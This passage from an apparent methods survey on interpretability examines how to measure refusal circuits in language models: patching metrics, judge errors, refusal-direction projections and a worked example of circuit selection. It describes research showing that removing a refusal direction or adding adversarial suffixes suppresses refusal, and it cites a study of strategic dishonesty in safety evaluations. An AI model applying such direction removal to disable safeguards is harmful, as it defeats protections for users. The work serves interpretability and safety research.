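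SE = √[p(1 − p) / n].

With p = 0.5 and n = 64, the standard error of a rate is 0.0625, or about 6 percentage points. The difference between two such rates, measured on separate sets of prompts, has a standard error of 8.8 points. The difference must exceed about 17 points, or 11 prompts, to be significant at the 5% level. Most single heads probably have much smaller effects, especially if backup heads compensate for them. At the 5% level, about 39 of 784 heads would appear significant even if none had any effect. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts, which would raise the total to 200,704 replies.

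The standard error is smaller when the model refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing, but the labels are then less sensitive to patching. For example, a patch can weaken a firm refusal considerably without turning it into compliance. Agreement rates have the same problem, as the Mistral-7B result in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* shows.

Labels also have no usable gradient, because a small change in an activation either leaves the chosen tokens the same or abruptly replaces one with another. A researcher can estimate a gradient by sampling replies at random and using the identity

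∇E[R] = E[(R − b) · ∇ log P(reply | prompt)],

where R is the label, E is the average over sampled replies, and b is a constant such as the average label. This treats each sampled reply as a stored response, with a positive weight if it is a refusal and a negative weight if it is not. The estimate is unbiased but noisy, because a single label has to provide the weight for every token in the reply.

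### Getting more from each reply

The easiest improvement is to pair the results by running the same prompts with and without the patch and counting how many labels change. Suppose a patch turns 4 of 64 refusals into compliant answers and changes no label in the other direction. The refusal rate falls by 6.25 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points instead of the roughly 8.8 for separate sets of prompts with rates near one half. By a simple sign test, six changes in one direction and none in the other are significant at the 5% level. After a standard correction for testing 784 heads, significance requires 15 such changes, or 23 points. Pairing therefore makes it practical to test a few chosen heads, but a search through all of them would still miss most small effects.

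Graded ratings can show changes that leave a reply's label the same. For example, if a patch lowers the average sycophancy rating from 80 to 74 on 64 questions, and the change has a standard deviation of 20 across questions, the standard error of the average change is 2.5 points. The drop is then detectable even if every reply still counts as sycophantic. For refusal, a researcher can similarly replace a classifier's label with its log-odds. If the classifier's probability of refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the label stays the same but the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 1.4. However, the log-odds measure the classifier's confidence, which may not match how firmly the model refuses.

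When the model always chooses the most likely token, a patch too weak to change any of those choices leaves the reply identical, so any deterministic score of the reply is identical too, however fine its scale. Sampling several replies per prompt can reveal weaker effects, but it multiplies the compute needed.

Another option is to patch larger parts of the model so that the effect is big enough to detect. Hu and colleagues did this when measuring their causal refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses after a patch from the matched harmful run. They tested 160 prompt pairs, patching blocks of one or three layers and one, three or six token positions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, patching three layers at the token just after the harmful word gave a peak refusal rate above 0.6, compared with about 0.3 at the final token.

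With 160 pairs, each of these rates has a standard error of about 4 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The paper gives little detail on how the researchers labelled the replies, so labelling errors are harder to assess. Larger blocks also make the location less precise. With six-token blocks, the final position slightly overtook the earlier one. Hu and colleagues explain that in short prompts, a six-token block ending at the final token also includes the tokens just after the harmful word. A block of three layers contains many heads and MLPs, so the result identifies a region to investigate rather than a circuit.

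### Errors in the labels

Judges agree more often about refusal than about compliance with harmful requests. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges agreed with the main ones on 94% to 95% of replies to benign requests when judging refusal, and on 85% to 91% of replies to harmful requests when judging compliance. Changing the compliance judge moved the study's overall compliance rate by at most 0.65 points, which is negligible when comparing whole defences but could matter for an attention head whose true effect is one or two points.

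A constant error rate does less harm than one might expect. If a judge wrongly labels a share f of non-refusals as refusals and misses a share g of refusals, then

measured rate = f + (1 − f − g) · true rate.

With error rates f and g both at 0.05, a true effect of 10 points appears as 9. Faithfulness and necessity don't change, because their numerators and denominators shrink by the same factor. Both results hold only if the error rates are the same in every run. Patching can change those rates by producing garbled text or half-refusals that are rare in ordinary replies.

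Error rates also depend heavily on the prompts. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared automated safety judges with human labels. On benign prompts, the judges flagged 352 of 1,435 replies as harmful, while people found 45. The judges missed 42% of the harmful replies, so about 26 of the 352 flags were correct. They often flagged harmless text because it contained sensitive words. The exact rates may not hold for text-only models, but a patch that only makes a harmless reply mention violence could plausibly change its safety score in the same way.

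Some disagreements are about definitions. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a judge initially flagged partial refusals, and refusals followed by general information about the topic. The researchers considered these false positives and rewrote the instructions to exclude them. *sudoLLM* likewise told its judge not to count a reply as a refusal if it made any attempt to answer. For a circuit study of what makes a model begin to decline, the original label might have been better.

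Researchers should fix the definition before patching and use the same judge for every run. A second judge from a different model family can reveal some errors. Hand-labelling a sample is more informative, and the sample should include both patched and ordinary replies.

### Search with a cheap metric, confirm with replies

Some recent work uses generated replies to search, but over layers and positions instead of individual heads or edges. The causal refusal rate is one example. Kompella and Mahajan also repeated their steering experiment at several layers and scored each by judged refusals. The rate peaked at 93% at layer 8 and fell to 29% by layer 14. At layer 10 it was 80%, compared with 65% in their main test at the same layer and strength, so small differences between layers are not very reliable.

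Researchers usually compromise by finding a circuit with a differentiable metric that takes little compute, then testing the circuit on generated replies. Yeo and colleagues looked for refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their metric was the difference in probability between one token that opens a compliant answer and the token "I". In Gemma, attribution patching on this metric often selected features for unrelated concepts such as creativity or programming syntax. Changing these features had little effect on the judged replies, which the researchers could not have learned from the token metric alone. Results improved when they first limited the search to the ten features per layer closest to a refusal direction.

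The researchers also checked whether their interventions damaged the model. One rival method selected the features whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Changing those features reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 62% to 23%, while the combined method reduced it only to 60%. This kind of check is essential because a broken model doesn't refuse, which can make almost any component look necessary for refusal. The researchers selected and tested features on the same prompts, so the results may overstate how well the selection generalises.

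*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* avoids this by using separate questions for each stage. Its procedure, which confirmed compact circuits for refusal but a much broader one for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, has four parts:

1. EAP-IG ranks the edges on one set of 64 questions, and a second set of 64 determines the size of the circuit.
2. The model writes replies to 64 new questions with only the circuit active, and again with the circuit removed. WildGuard labels refusals, and GPT-4.1-mini rates sycophancy and, in a separate prompt, coherence.
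3. Random circuits with the same number of edges go through the same tests. Where the selected circuit forms complete paths through the model, so do the random ones.
4. A paired bootstrap gives confidence intervals. It repeatedly draws a random sample of the questions, keeps all conditions for each question together, and recalculates the differences.

Testing one circuit this way takes 6 × 64 = 384 replies, compared with 50,176 for all heads. The six runs are two unpatched, two with the selected circuit and two with a random circuit of the same size. The expected effects are also much larger, often tens of points, so 64 questions can be enough. The runs with the random circuit show whether disrupting the same number of random edges also changes the behaviour.

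Confirmation can rule out a bad circuit, but it can't identify the components that the search metric missed. If the model still refuses after the circuit is removed, the researcher knows only that something else can produce the refusal. The researcher can partly address this by generating replies for the 30 highest-ranked heads and for 30 chosen at random from the rest, which takes 3,840 replies on 64 prompts. If several of the random heads have clear effects, the search metric is missing important components, and the researcher should repeat the search with a different metric.

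## Projection onto a behaviour direction

A researcher can also measure a behaviour inside the model, before the model generates any text. For refusal, the researcher finds a direction in activation space that distinguishes refusal from compliance, then measures how far a run's activation extends along it.

### The metric and its direction

The researcher chooses a layer L, a token position and a vector r associated with the behaviour. If h is the residual stream at that layer and position, the metric is the dot product

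m = r̂ · h, where r̂ = r / ‖r‖.

Dividing r by its length ‖r‖ gives a unit vector, so the length of r doesn't affect the result. If the researcher reads several positions, m is usually the average over those positions.

The usual choice for r is a difference in means:

r = mean of h over prompts that show the behaviour − mean of h over prompts that don't.

For refusal, the two groups are typically harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector at every layer for each formatting token that follows the request. They then chose among the candidates by how effectively each changed refusal on validation prompts, not by how well it separated the two groups. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it didn't. It takes activations at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and four tokens earlier in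 Llama-3.1-8B.

That study measures cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of h, so a component can change the score without writing anything along r. Suppose h has length 10 and a projection of 3 onto r, so the cosine is 0.30. If a component adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to both h and r, the projection is still 3, but the cosine falls to 0.21, and the component would appear to work against refusal.

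Logit difference is, up to scale, a projection onto the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors. Projection onto a behaviour direction instead uses a vector estimated from data, usually at an earlier layer.

### Attribution, gradients and patching

Researchers use the projection in three ways that can rank the same components differently.

Direct attribution measures how much each component writes along the direction. These contributions and that of the token embedding add up to the metric, as with logit difference, and one forward pass is enough to compute them all.

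The gradient of m with respect to an earlier activation measures how a small change there would alter the projection, including through other components. Patching with m as the metric gives the exact indirect effect.

In this invented example, the researcher reads the projection at layer 15. Head A responds to a harmful word and passes a signal to head B, which writes 3.0 with the signal and 0.5 without it. Head C writes 4.0 on every prompt. Head D turns the result into refusal words.

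| Head | Layer | Amount written along r̂, harmful run | Change in m when patched from the harmless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.2 | −2.7 |
| B | 10 | 3.0 | −2.5 |
| C | 12 | 4.0 | 0 |
| D | 18 | not counted | 0 |

Direct attribution ranks head C first, although head C does not help distinguish the prompts. Subtracting each head's contribution in the harmless run would fix that, but head A would still score only 0.2, because direct attribution leaves out head A's effect through head B.

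Arditi and colleagues used direct attribution, which they call direct feature attribution, on Qwen 1.8B. They ranked the attention heads by how much they wrote along the refusal direction at the last token of harmful requests, and selected the top eight. When the request ended with a suffix that made the model comply, these heads wrote much less along the direction and attended to the suffix instead of the request. The heads' contribution therefore varies with refusal, but attribution alone can't show that changing one of them would change the reply.

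In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) scored heads and individual MLP neurons in six models, using a separate direction for each layer. They computed the directions from generated replies, so differences in wording between refusals and helpful answers can affect the scores. They also averaged the scores over refusals only, which would rank head C first. Because they didn't scale the directions to unit length, the same contribution can count for more at one layer than at another.

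They also ran patching experiments with the projection as the outcome. They identified heads that attend more to "bomb" than to "model" in otherwise identical requests, then swapped these heads' activations between the paired prompts. The swaps accounted for 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in projection in one direction of copying and 39.4% to 70.6% in the other, in five of the six models. To check the effect on behaviour, they strengthened the selected heads and neurons, which raised the average share of safe replies to adversarial prompts from 43.2% to 69.7%.

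*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) replaces the dot product with a trained probe. It applies the probe to one head's output at a time and treats a score near 1 as promoting refusal and a score near 0 as suppressing it. The scores can be misleading if the probe was trained on complete activations. For example, a logistic probe with a constant term of −2 gives a score of 0.12 to a head whose output is zero. The dot product with the probe's weights would correctly give zero.

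Direct attribution and the gradient are closely related. With its attention weights fixed, a head applies a linear map W to what it reads, and

r · (Wx) = (Wᵀr) · x.

Wᵀr is the direction in the head's input that makes the head write along r. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) adds up these vectors over all heads to map the refusal direction back to the previous layer. This recovers only part of the gradient, because it omits the MLPs and any change in where the heads attend.

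Contributions at layer L add up exactly, but the effects of interventions at earlier layers may not. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) changes features in pairs and compares the resulting shift in an internal refusal score with the sum of the shifts from changing each feature alone. If the two differ, the features interact, which a ranking of single features can't show.

### Finding features upstream of refusal

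In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2b-it computes its refusal direction. Their metric was the projection onto this direction at layer 15, at the last token of the prompt. They took the metric's gradient with respect to the residual stream at layer 5 and used it to score features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature's score was the dot product of its direction with the gradient, summed over all prompt tokens.

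They wrote three prompts close to the border between refusal and compliance. The model answered all three.

| Prompt | Some of the highest-scoring features |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory experiment on a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Dangerous, scam, hiding, fake |

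The lowest-scoring features for the hugging prompt included social gestures, farewells and greetings, which suggest a harmless reading of the request.

To test for a causal effect, Lee and colleagues added selected high-scoring features to the activations at the prompt tokens, usually at each feature's maximum recorded strength. The model then refused, and the stated reasons matched the added feature. With "infectious disease" added, for example, the refusal included the phrase "potentially dangerous pathogen". On the hugging prompt, the top features also moved the projection much more than randomly chosen ones did.

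A reader commenting on the post objected that a model may decide to refuse first and invent a reason afterwards, so its stated reasons are weak evidence about the decision. This is a fair objection to inferring how the model decided from its reply, but it doesn't affect the measured change in the projection.

The researchers note that they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote the prompts by hand, so the results may not hold for typical requests. Summing over tokens can also hide effects at particular words. One high-scoring feature for the laboratory prompt had no clear interpretation.

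The score measures how the projection would change if a feature became stronger, but not how active the feature is on the prompt. "Sexual content" could therefore score highly for the hugging prompt even if it were inactive. Attribution patching, which also uses the change in activation between two runs, gives zero to a feature that is inactive in both. This makes the study better evidence of what could make the model refuse a borderline request than of what produces its ordinary refusals.

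Lee and colleagues conjecture that the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because the metric would be saturated and the gradient would carry little information. They didn't test this. The projection has no upper limit, so any saturation would have to come from the layers that compute it, for example saturated attention. In that case, averaging gradients, as EAP-IG does, might help.

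### What the metric gains and where the circuit ends

The projection has several of the properties that a substitute for logit difference needs. It is continuous and differentiable, and it responds to small contributions. It also takes less compute than a token metric, because the forward pass can stop at layer L.

The projection m also doesn't need a list of refusal words. If the components that choose between "Sorry" and "I can't" come after layer L, patching them leaves m unchanged. But m can depend on the wording of the refusal if a researcher computes the direction from replies or reads it close to the output.

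The corresponding disadvantage is that every component after layer L has an effect of exactly zero. In Gemma-2-2b-it, a projection at layer 15 excludes the last 10 of 26 layers. Head D in the earlier example may be essential for turning the signal into a refusal, but patching it cannot change a number computed three layers before. The circuit therefore ends at layer L because the researcher chose to measure there, and its endpoint is not evidence of where the model finishes computing the behaviour. Similarly, a reading at the last prompt token leaves out everything that happens during the reply.

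Projecting at a later layer includes the effects of more components, but it may measure the response's opening words rather than the behaviour. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B on questions it couldn't answer, where a refusal usually begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei trained a probe on the last layer to distinguish refusals from wrong answers. When the probe's direction was converted to token scores, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all versions of "as".

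Adding a version of this direction made 97% of replies that had been wrong begin with a typical refusal opening, but only 30% were actually refusals. Forcing the model to start with such a word, without changing its activations, gave about the same refusal rate. A projection onto this direction is therefore close to a proxy-token metric and has the same weakness. The refusals in this test were admissions of ignorance, so the numbers may differ for refusals of harmful requests.

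### Harmfulness and refusal

All this assumes that the direction represents the behaviour. But a difference in means between harmful requests that a model refuses and harmless requests that it answers combines the harmfulness of the request with the model's refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying the model's mistakes: harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations on these requests with the average for refused harmful requests and the average for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

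The researchers computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Their average cosine similarity in Llama 2 was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, refusal rates peaked at 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2.

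The harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusal, but a second test showed that their effects differ. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

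For patching, this means that a head which only recognises harm can score highly on a supposed refusal metric. The difference in means splits exactly into two parts:

(refused harmful − answered harmless) = (refused harmful − answered harmful) + (answered harmful − answered harmless).

The first part compares refusal with compliance among harmful requests. The second compares harmful with harmless requests when the model answers both.

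*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions built from these groups. The direction from refused versus answered harmless requests had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the standard one. Sampling noise explains little of this, because directions from separate halves of the data agreed at 0.77 for the harmless-request direction and 0.92 for the standard one. However, the similarity was 0.39 when the standard direction came from a different benchmark. The direction from refused versus answered harmful requests was closer to the standard one, at 0.47. Comparing refused with answered requests of similar harmfulness is therefore a better way to target refusal, although the refused ones may still be more obviously harmful.

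### One direction or several

Refusal may also involve several directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimising their effect on the model's replies, instead of computing a difference in means. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and directions sampled from these cones affected refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of several perpendicular directions with non-negative weights.

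Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one can change the activation along another in later layers, because those layers are nonlinear. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, under which removing either direction must leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still influenced refusal, though the ones found later had weaker effects.

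A component that writes only along one of these other directions would score zero on the mean-difference projection, even if it promotes refusal. But the search shows only that a direction can influence refusal, not that the model normally uses it. The researchers also optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they note may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

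*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds that different kinds of refusal have different directions. It computes directions for 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. Directions for different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions from different samples of the same category usually had a similarity of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories.

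*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found closer agreement between the directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals on safety grounds. Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The paper also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this follows geometrically from the first result, so it isn't additional evidence for a shared mechanism.

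A classifier trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. A circuit found with one direction may therefore only partly explain the other kind of refusal. Son and colleagues also scored heads by projection, then disabled or patched them and measured the change in projection. They say that this doesn't establish a complete circuit.

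### Topic in the difference of means

A difference in means includes anything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose refused prompts are mostly about weapons and answered prompts are mostly about cooking. If the group means differ by 3 units along a refusal axis and 4 along a perpendicular topic axis, the unit vector r̂ has components of 0.6 and 0.8. A head that writes one unit of topic then scores 0.8, higher than the 0.6 scored by a head that writes one unit of refusal.

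Kazei observed a similar problem. In Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in means was 63° from the probe direction and included information about the question's topic and how recent its subject was. Training a probe to separate individual examples can reduce this problem, but good separation doesn't guarantee a strong causal effect. When Kazei retrained the probe on activations taken before the final normalisation step, it separated the groups equally well but had about half the effect on the model's output.

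Matched prompts address this problem. Son and colleagues wrote 213 groups of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each group had one prompt meant to draw a knowledge refusal, one meant to draw a safety refusal, and an answerable version of each. They kept only groups in which all six models refused and answered as intended. The difference between a refused prompt and its answerable version should contain much less information about the topic, though it still includes whatever makes the request unsafe or unanswerable.

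The 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* are not matched in this way, because most share one pool of harmless prompts. Two checks suggest that topic does not fully explain the differences. First, every category covers many subjects, and politics and law appear in all 11. Second, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then steered the model with the direction computed from the rewrites. For four of the six rewrites, steering shifted the model's stated reasons towards the intended kind. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50.

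### What adding and removing the direction establishes

Arditi and colleagues found in 13 chat models that removing the mean-difference direction sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests, and that adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence that the projection onto this single direction affects refusal rather than only correlating with it. They use "refusal direction" as a functional label and leave open what the direction represents.

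The experiments don't establish that this is the only suitable direction. Strong steering along any of the 11 category directions made Gemma-2-9B refuse at least 92% of harmful requests, and nearly as many harmless ones. Kazei found three directions, 50° to 81° apart, that all produced refusal openings. Adding a vector is therefore a weak test of whether a patching metric uses the right direction.

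Removal is more selective, since removing any one of the category directions from Gemma-2-9B stopped at most 14% of refusals on a mixed set of prompts. Removing a direction built from mixed prompts had a much broader effect, which supports the idea of a shared component. But Wollschläger and colleagues show that a direction can pass the removal test without being unique.

Large interventions do not show that small changes in the projection matter. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection, m, is above 5, and a patch lowers m from 9 to 7. The metric attributes two units of refusal to the patched component, but the model still refuses. The change could still matter in combination with others. A circuit can also reproduce the projection without restoring refusal, so the projection and refusal need separate tests.

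The defence is weaker for models that reason before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four such models and found that removing a mean-difference direction affected refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The removal also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. In these models the direction seems more entangled with general abilities, so a patch could change the projection for reasons unrelated to refusal.

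## A worked example: which components each metric selects

All the metrics described so far can miss components or credit the wrong ones. The example below scores four components with several of these metrics and shows how the resulting circuits differ. The numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, so they are not evidence of how often such disagreements occur in real models.

### Four components

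A researcher has a compliant run and a matched refusing run, and copies one component's activation at a time from the refusing run into the compliant one. Every reply starts with one of four tokens. "I" (as in "I can't") and "Sorry" begin refusals, while "Sure" and "The" normally begin helpful answers.

| Run | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "The" | Change in projection | Change in judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
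| Compliant, unpatched | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.15 | – | – |
| H patched in | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +5 | +50 points |
| W patched in | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| F patched in | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| D patched in | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | +30 points |

H detects harm. W affects how a refusal is worded, and F affects whether a helpful answer opens with a chatty "Sure" or goes straight to the point. D comes after the projection layer and changes the reply only after the first token, for instance by making the model stop partway through an answer. The judged refusals are averages over many sampled replies.

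The choice of tokens is realistic. On open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that "I" opened 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals but only 1.7% of its other replies, which most often began with "The". *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B assigns "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests.

Component D is exaggerated. Its extra refusals must all begin with "Sure" or "The", and only 15% of replies begin with "The", so at least half of the extra refusals begin with "Sure". Howard and colleagues found that refusals that start by offering to help are very rare. A component like D is more plausible in a model that discusses a request before deciding whether to answer it.

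### The calculations

In the unpatched run, P = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the refusal log-odds are log(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. Patching H raises P to 0.50 and the log-odds to 0, an effect of 2.94. The other three patches leave P at 0.05, so their effect is zero.

The logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities:

- unpatched: log(0.01/0.80) = −4.38
- H: log(0.10/0.40) = −1.39, an effect of 3.00
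- W: log(0.025/0.80) = −3.47, an effect of 0.92
- F: log(0.01/0.30) = −3.40, an effect of 0.98

D leaves both probabilities alone and scores zero. The KL divergence, with the compliant run as the first argument, is

- H: 0.04 log(0.04/0.40) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.10) + 0.80 log(0.80/0.40) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.10) = 0.500
- W: 0.04 log(0.04/0.025) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.025) = 0.010
- F: 0.80 log(0.80/0.30) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.65) = 0.565

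and again zero for D. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend collecting patching results in a table with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. The last row here lists the circuit that results if the researcher keeps every component with at least a quarter of the column's top score.

| Patch | Refusal log-odds | "Sorry" minus "Sure" | KL from compliant run | Projection | Judged refusals (points) |
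|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2.94 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 5 | 50 |
| W | 0 | 0.92 | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0.98 | 0.565 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Circuit** | H | H, F, W | F, H | H | H, D |

The five metrics produce four different circuits, and only H is in all of them. The judge metric selects both components that cause refusals, but only because the example defines the behaviour as judged refusals. A real judge makes errors and misses small effects.

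The choice of metric doesn't always change the selected components this much. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same heads and neurons with KL divergence as with similarity to an internal vector.

### Why the circuits differ

Each metric selects the components that change the quantity it measures. It misses components that affect only other words or positions, including later ones.

F enters the logit-difference circuit because it lowers the logit of "Sure". It leaves the logit of "Sorry" unchanged and does not make the model more likely to refuse. A log-sum-exp margin with "I" and "Sorry" in the refusal list and only "Sure" in the compliance list also gives F a score of 0.98. Adding "The" to the compliance list reduces F's score to zero, so the error comes from an incomplete list. W's score depends on the choice of refusal word, and is −0.47 when "I" replaces "Sorry".

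F has the highest KL because it moves the most probability. It moves 0.50 from one helpful opening to another, while H moves 0.45 from helpful openings to refusals. Measuring the distance to the refusing run corrects this. Suppose that run has probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05, in the same order as before. H then reduces the distance by 2.02 nats and F reduces it by 0.02, while W increases it by 0.15, so the circuit contains only H.

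The refusal log-odds and the projection select the same circuit here, but they can select different ones. For example, a component after the projection layer that made "I" more likely as the first token would be in the log-odds circuit but not in the projection circuit.

Research on multiple-choice tests provides a real parallel to D. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answer option with the most probable first token against the answer in the generated text. On opinion questions, the two differed in up to 66% of cases for Llama-2-7B-chat, partly because the model refused to answer in the text. First-token scores can therefore be a poor guide to replies, but this mismatch isn't evidence of a late-acting component. The first-token method compared only the listed options, so it could record a choice even when the model was about to write something else.

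### Stored responses

The table omits the likelihood of stored responses because the four probabilities don't determine it. W raises the log-probability of the first token by 0.92 nats for a stored refusal that begins with "Sorry" and lowers it by 0.47 for one that begins with "I". If equal numbers of both were stored, W's average effect would still be positive, at 0.22 nats, even though W doesn't change the total probability of refusing.

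Suppose the stored refusal begins "I can't help with that". D makes the model turn back after starting an answer, which this refusal doesn't do, so D may barely change the refusal's likelihood. D does make the stored helpful answer less likely. If the share of helpful replies falls from 95% to 65% and every helpful reply loses the same proportion, the stored answer's log-probability falls by log(0.95/0.65) = 0.38. H scores 3.00 from the first tokens alone when the stored responses begin with "I" and "Sure", so D would have at most 13% of the top score and be left out of the circuit.

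The result changes if the stored refusal starts with "Sure" and then declines. Such replies are rare in the unpatched run, so D could raise their log-likelihood by several nats and easily pass the threshold. The formula used by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues can therefore select or exclude the same component depending on the kind of refusal in the dataset.

### Changing the threshold

A quarter of the top score is an arbitrary cut-off. The next table applies other thresholds to the same scores.

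| Share of top score required | Refusal log-odds | "Sorry" minus "Sure" | KL from compliant run | Projection | Judged refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | H | H, F, W | F, H, W | H | H, D |
| 25% | H | H, F, W | F, H | H | H, D |
| 32% | H | H, F | F, H | H | H, D |
| 50% | H | H | F, H | H | H, D |
| 90% | H | H | F | H | H |

F and W could easily drop out of the logit-difference circuit, since they have only 33% and 31% of the top score. W would miss even the 25% threshold if its patch raised the probability of "Sorry" to 0.021 instead of 0.025. At the 90% threshold, the KL circuit loses H and keeps only F, which has no effect on refusal. That result depends on the order of the KL divergence's arguments. This example puts the reference run first, as Conmy and colleagues do. In the opposite order, H scores 0.833 and F scores 0.659, so the 90% circuit contains only H.

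D stays in the judge's circuit at thresholds up to 60%, but the refusal rates behind its score are estimates. If the researcher samples 64 independent replies for each condition and the unpatched refusal rate is 5%, D's measured effect would fall below the 50% threshold (half of H's measured effect) in roughly a quarter of repeated experiments, and below the 25% threshold in well under 1%.

How similar two metrics appear can also depend as much on the threshold as on the metrics themselves. A common measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For the log-odds and the logit difference, the index is 0.33 at the 25% threshold and 1 at the 50% threshold. For the log-odds and KL, it is 0.50 at both thresholds and 0 at 90%.

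Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, warn that the selection step can turn small changes in scores into large differences between circuits. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets, and ask researchers to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Even with one metric and one threshold, resampling can change EAP-IG circuits considerably. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a variant that reduces this problem.

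### Other ways to choose a cut-off

An absolute threshold doesn't carry over from one metric to another. A threshold of 0.55 nats keeps F and drops H under KL, but keeps H, F and W under the logit difference. ACDC also uses an absolute threshold, so a value that works for KL has no particular meaning for a logit difference.

Keeping a fixed number of components avoids the problem of units but can include components that have no effect. If the researcher keeps the top two by log-odds, H ranks first and three components tie for second at zero. A program that breaks ties by a fixed component order, as the search in *LAWFUL* (2026) does, would choose the second component arbitrarily.

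Selecting the highest scores can also leave a circuit without a complete path from input to output. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) avoids this by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far. It then removes anything with no path back to the input. This way, a component with a weak score can join the circuit because it connects a strong one to the output. For example, if H reached the output only through W, a connected KL circuit containing H would also need W, despite W's score of 0.010.

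Researchers can also report results for many cut-offs. *LAWFUL* returns a series of nested circuits for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and calculate the area under the curve. The results then no longer depend on one threshold, but they still depend on the metric. In the example, KL ranks F above H however many components the researcher keeps.

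### Scoring the circuits with other metrics

A circuit's score on the metric that selected it is weak evidence that the extra components belong in it. For example, suppose the researcher patches H, F and W together and their effects on the logits add up, which need not happen with real components. Multiplying the changes each patch makes to the tokens' odds and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.23 for "I", 0.23 for "Sorry", 0.14 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "The".

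| Components patched together | "Sorry" minus "Sure" | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| H | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| H, F, W | 4.89 | 2.79 |

Adding F and W to H increases the effect on the logit difference by 63%. On the refusal log-odds, the larger circuit does slightly worse than H alone, because F makes "The" more likely at the expense of every other opening, including the refusals. The second column shows that F and W are false positives, but it can't show that D is missing, because adding D to H changes neither score. D's effect would show only in the generated replies.

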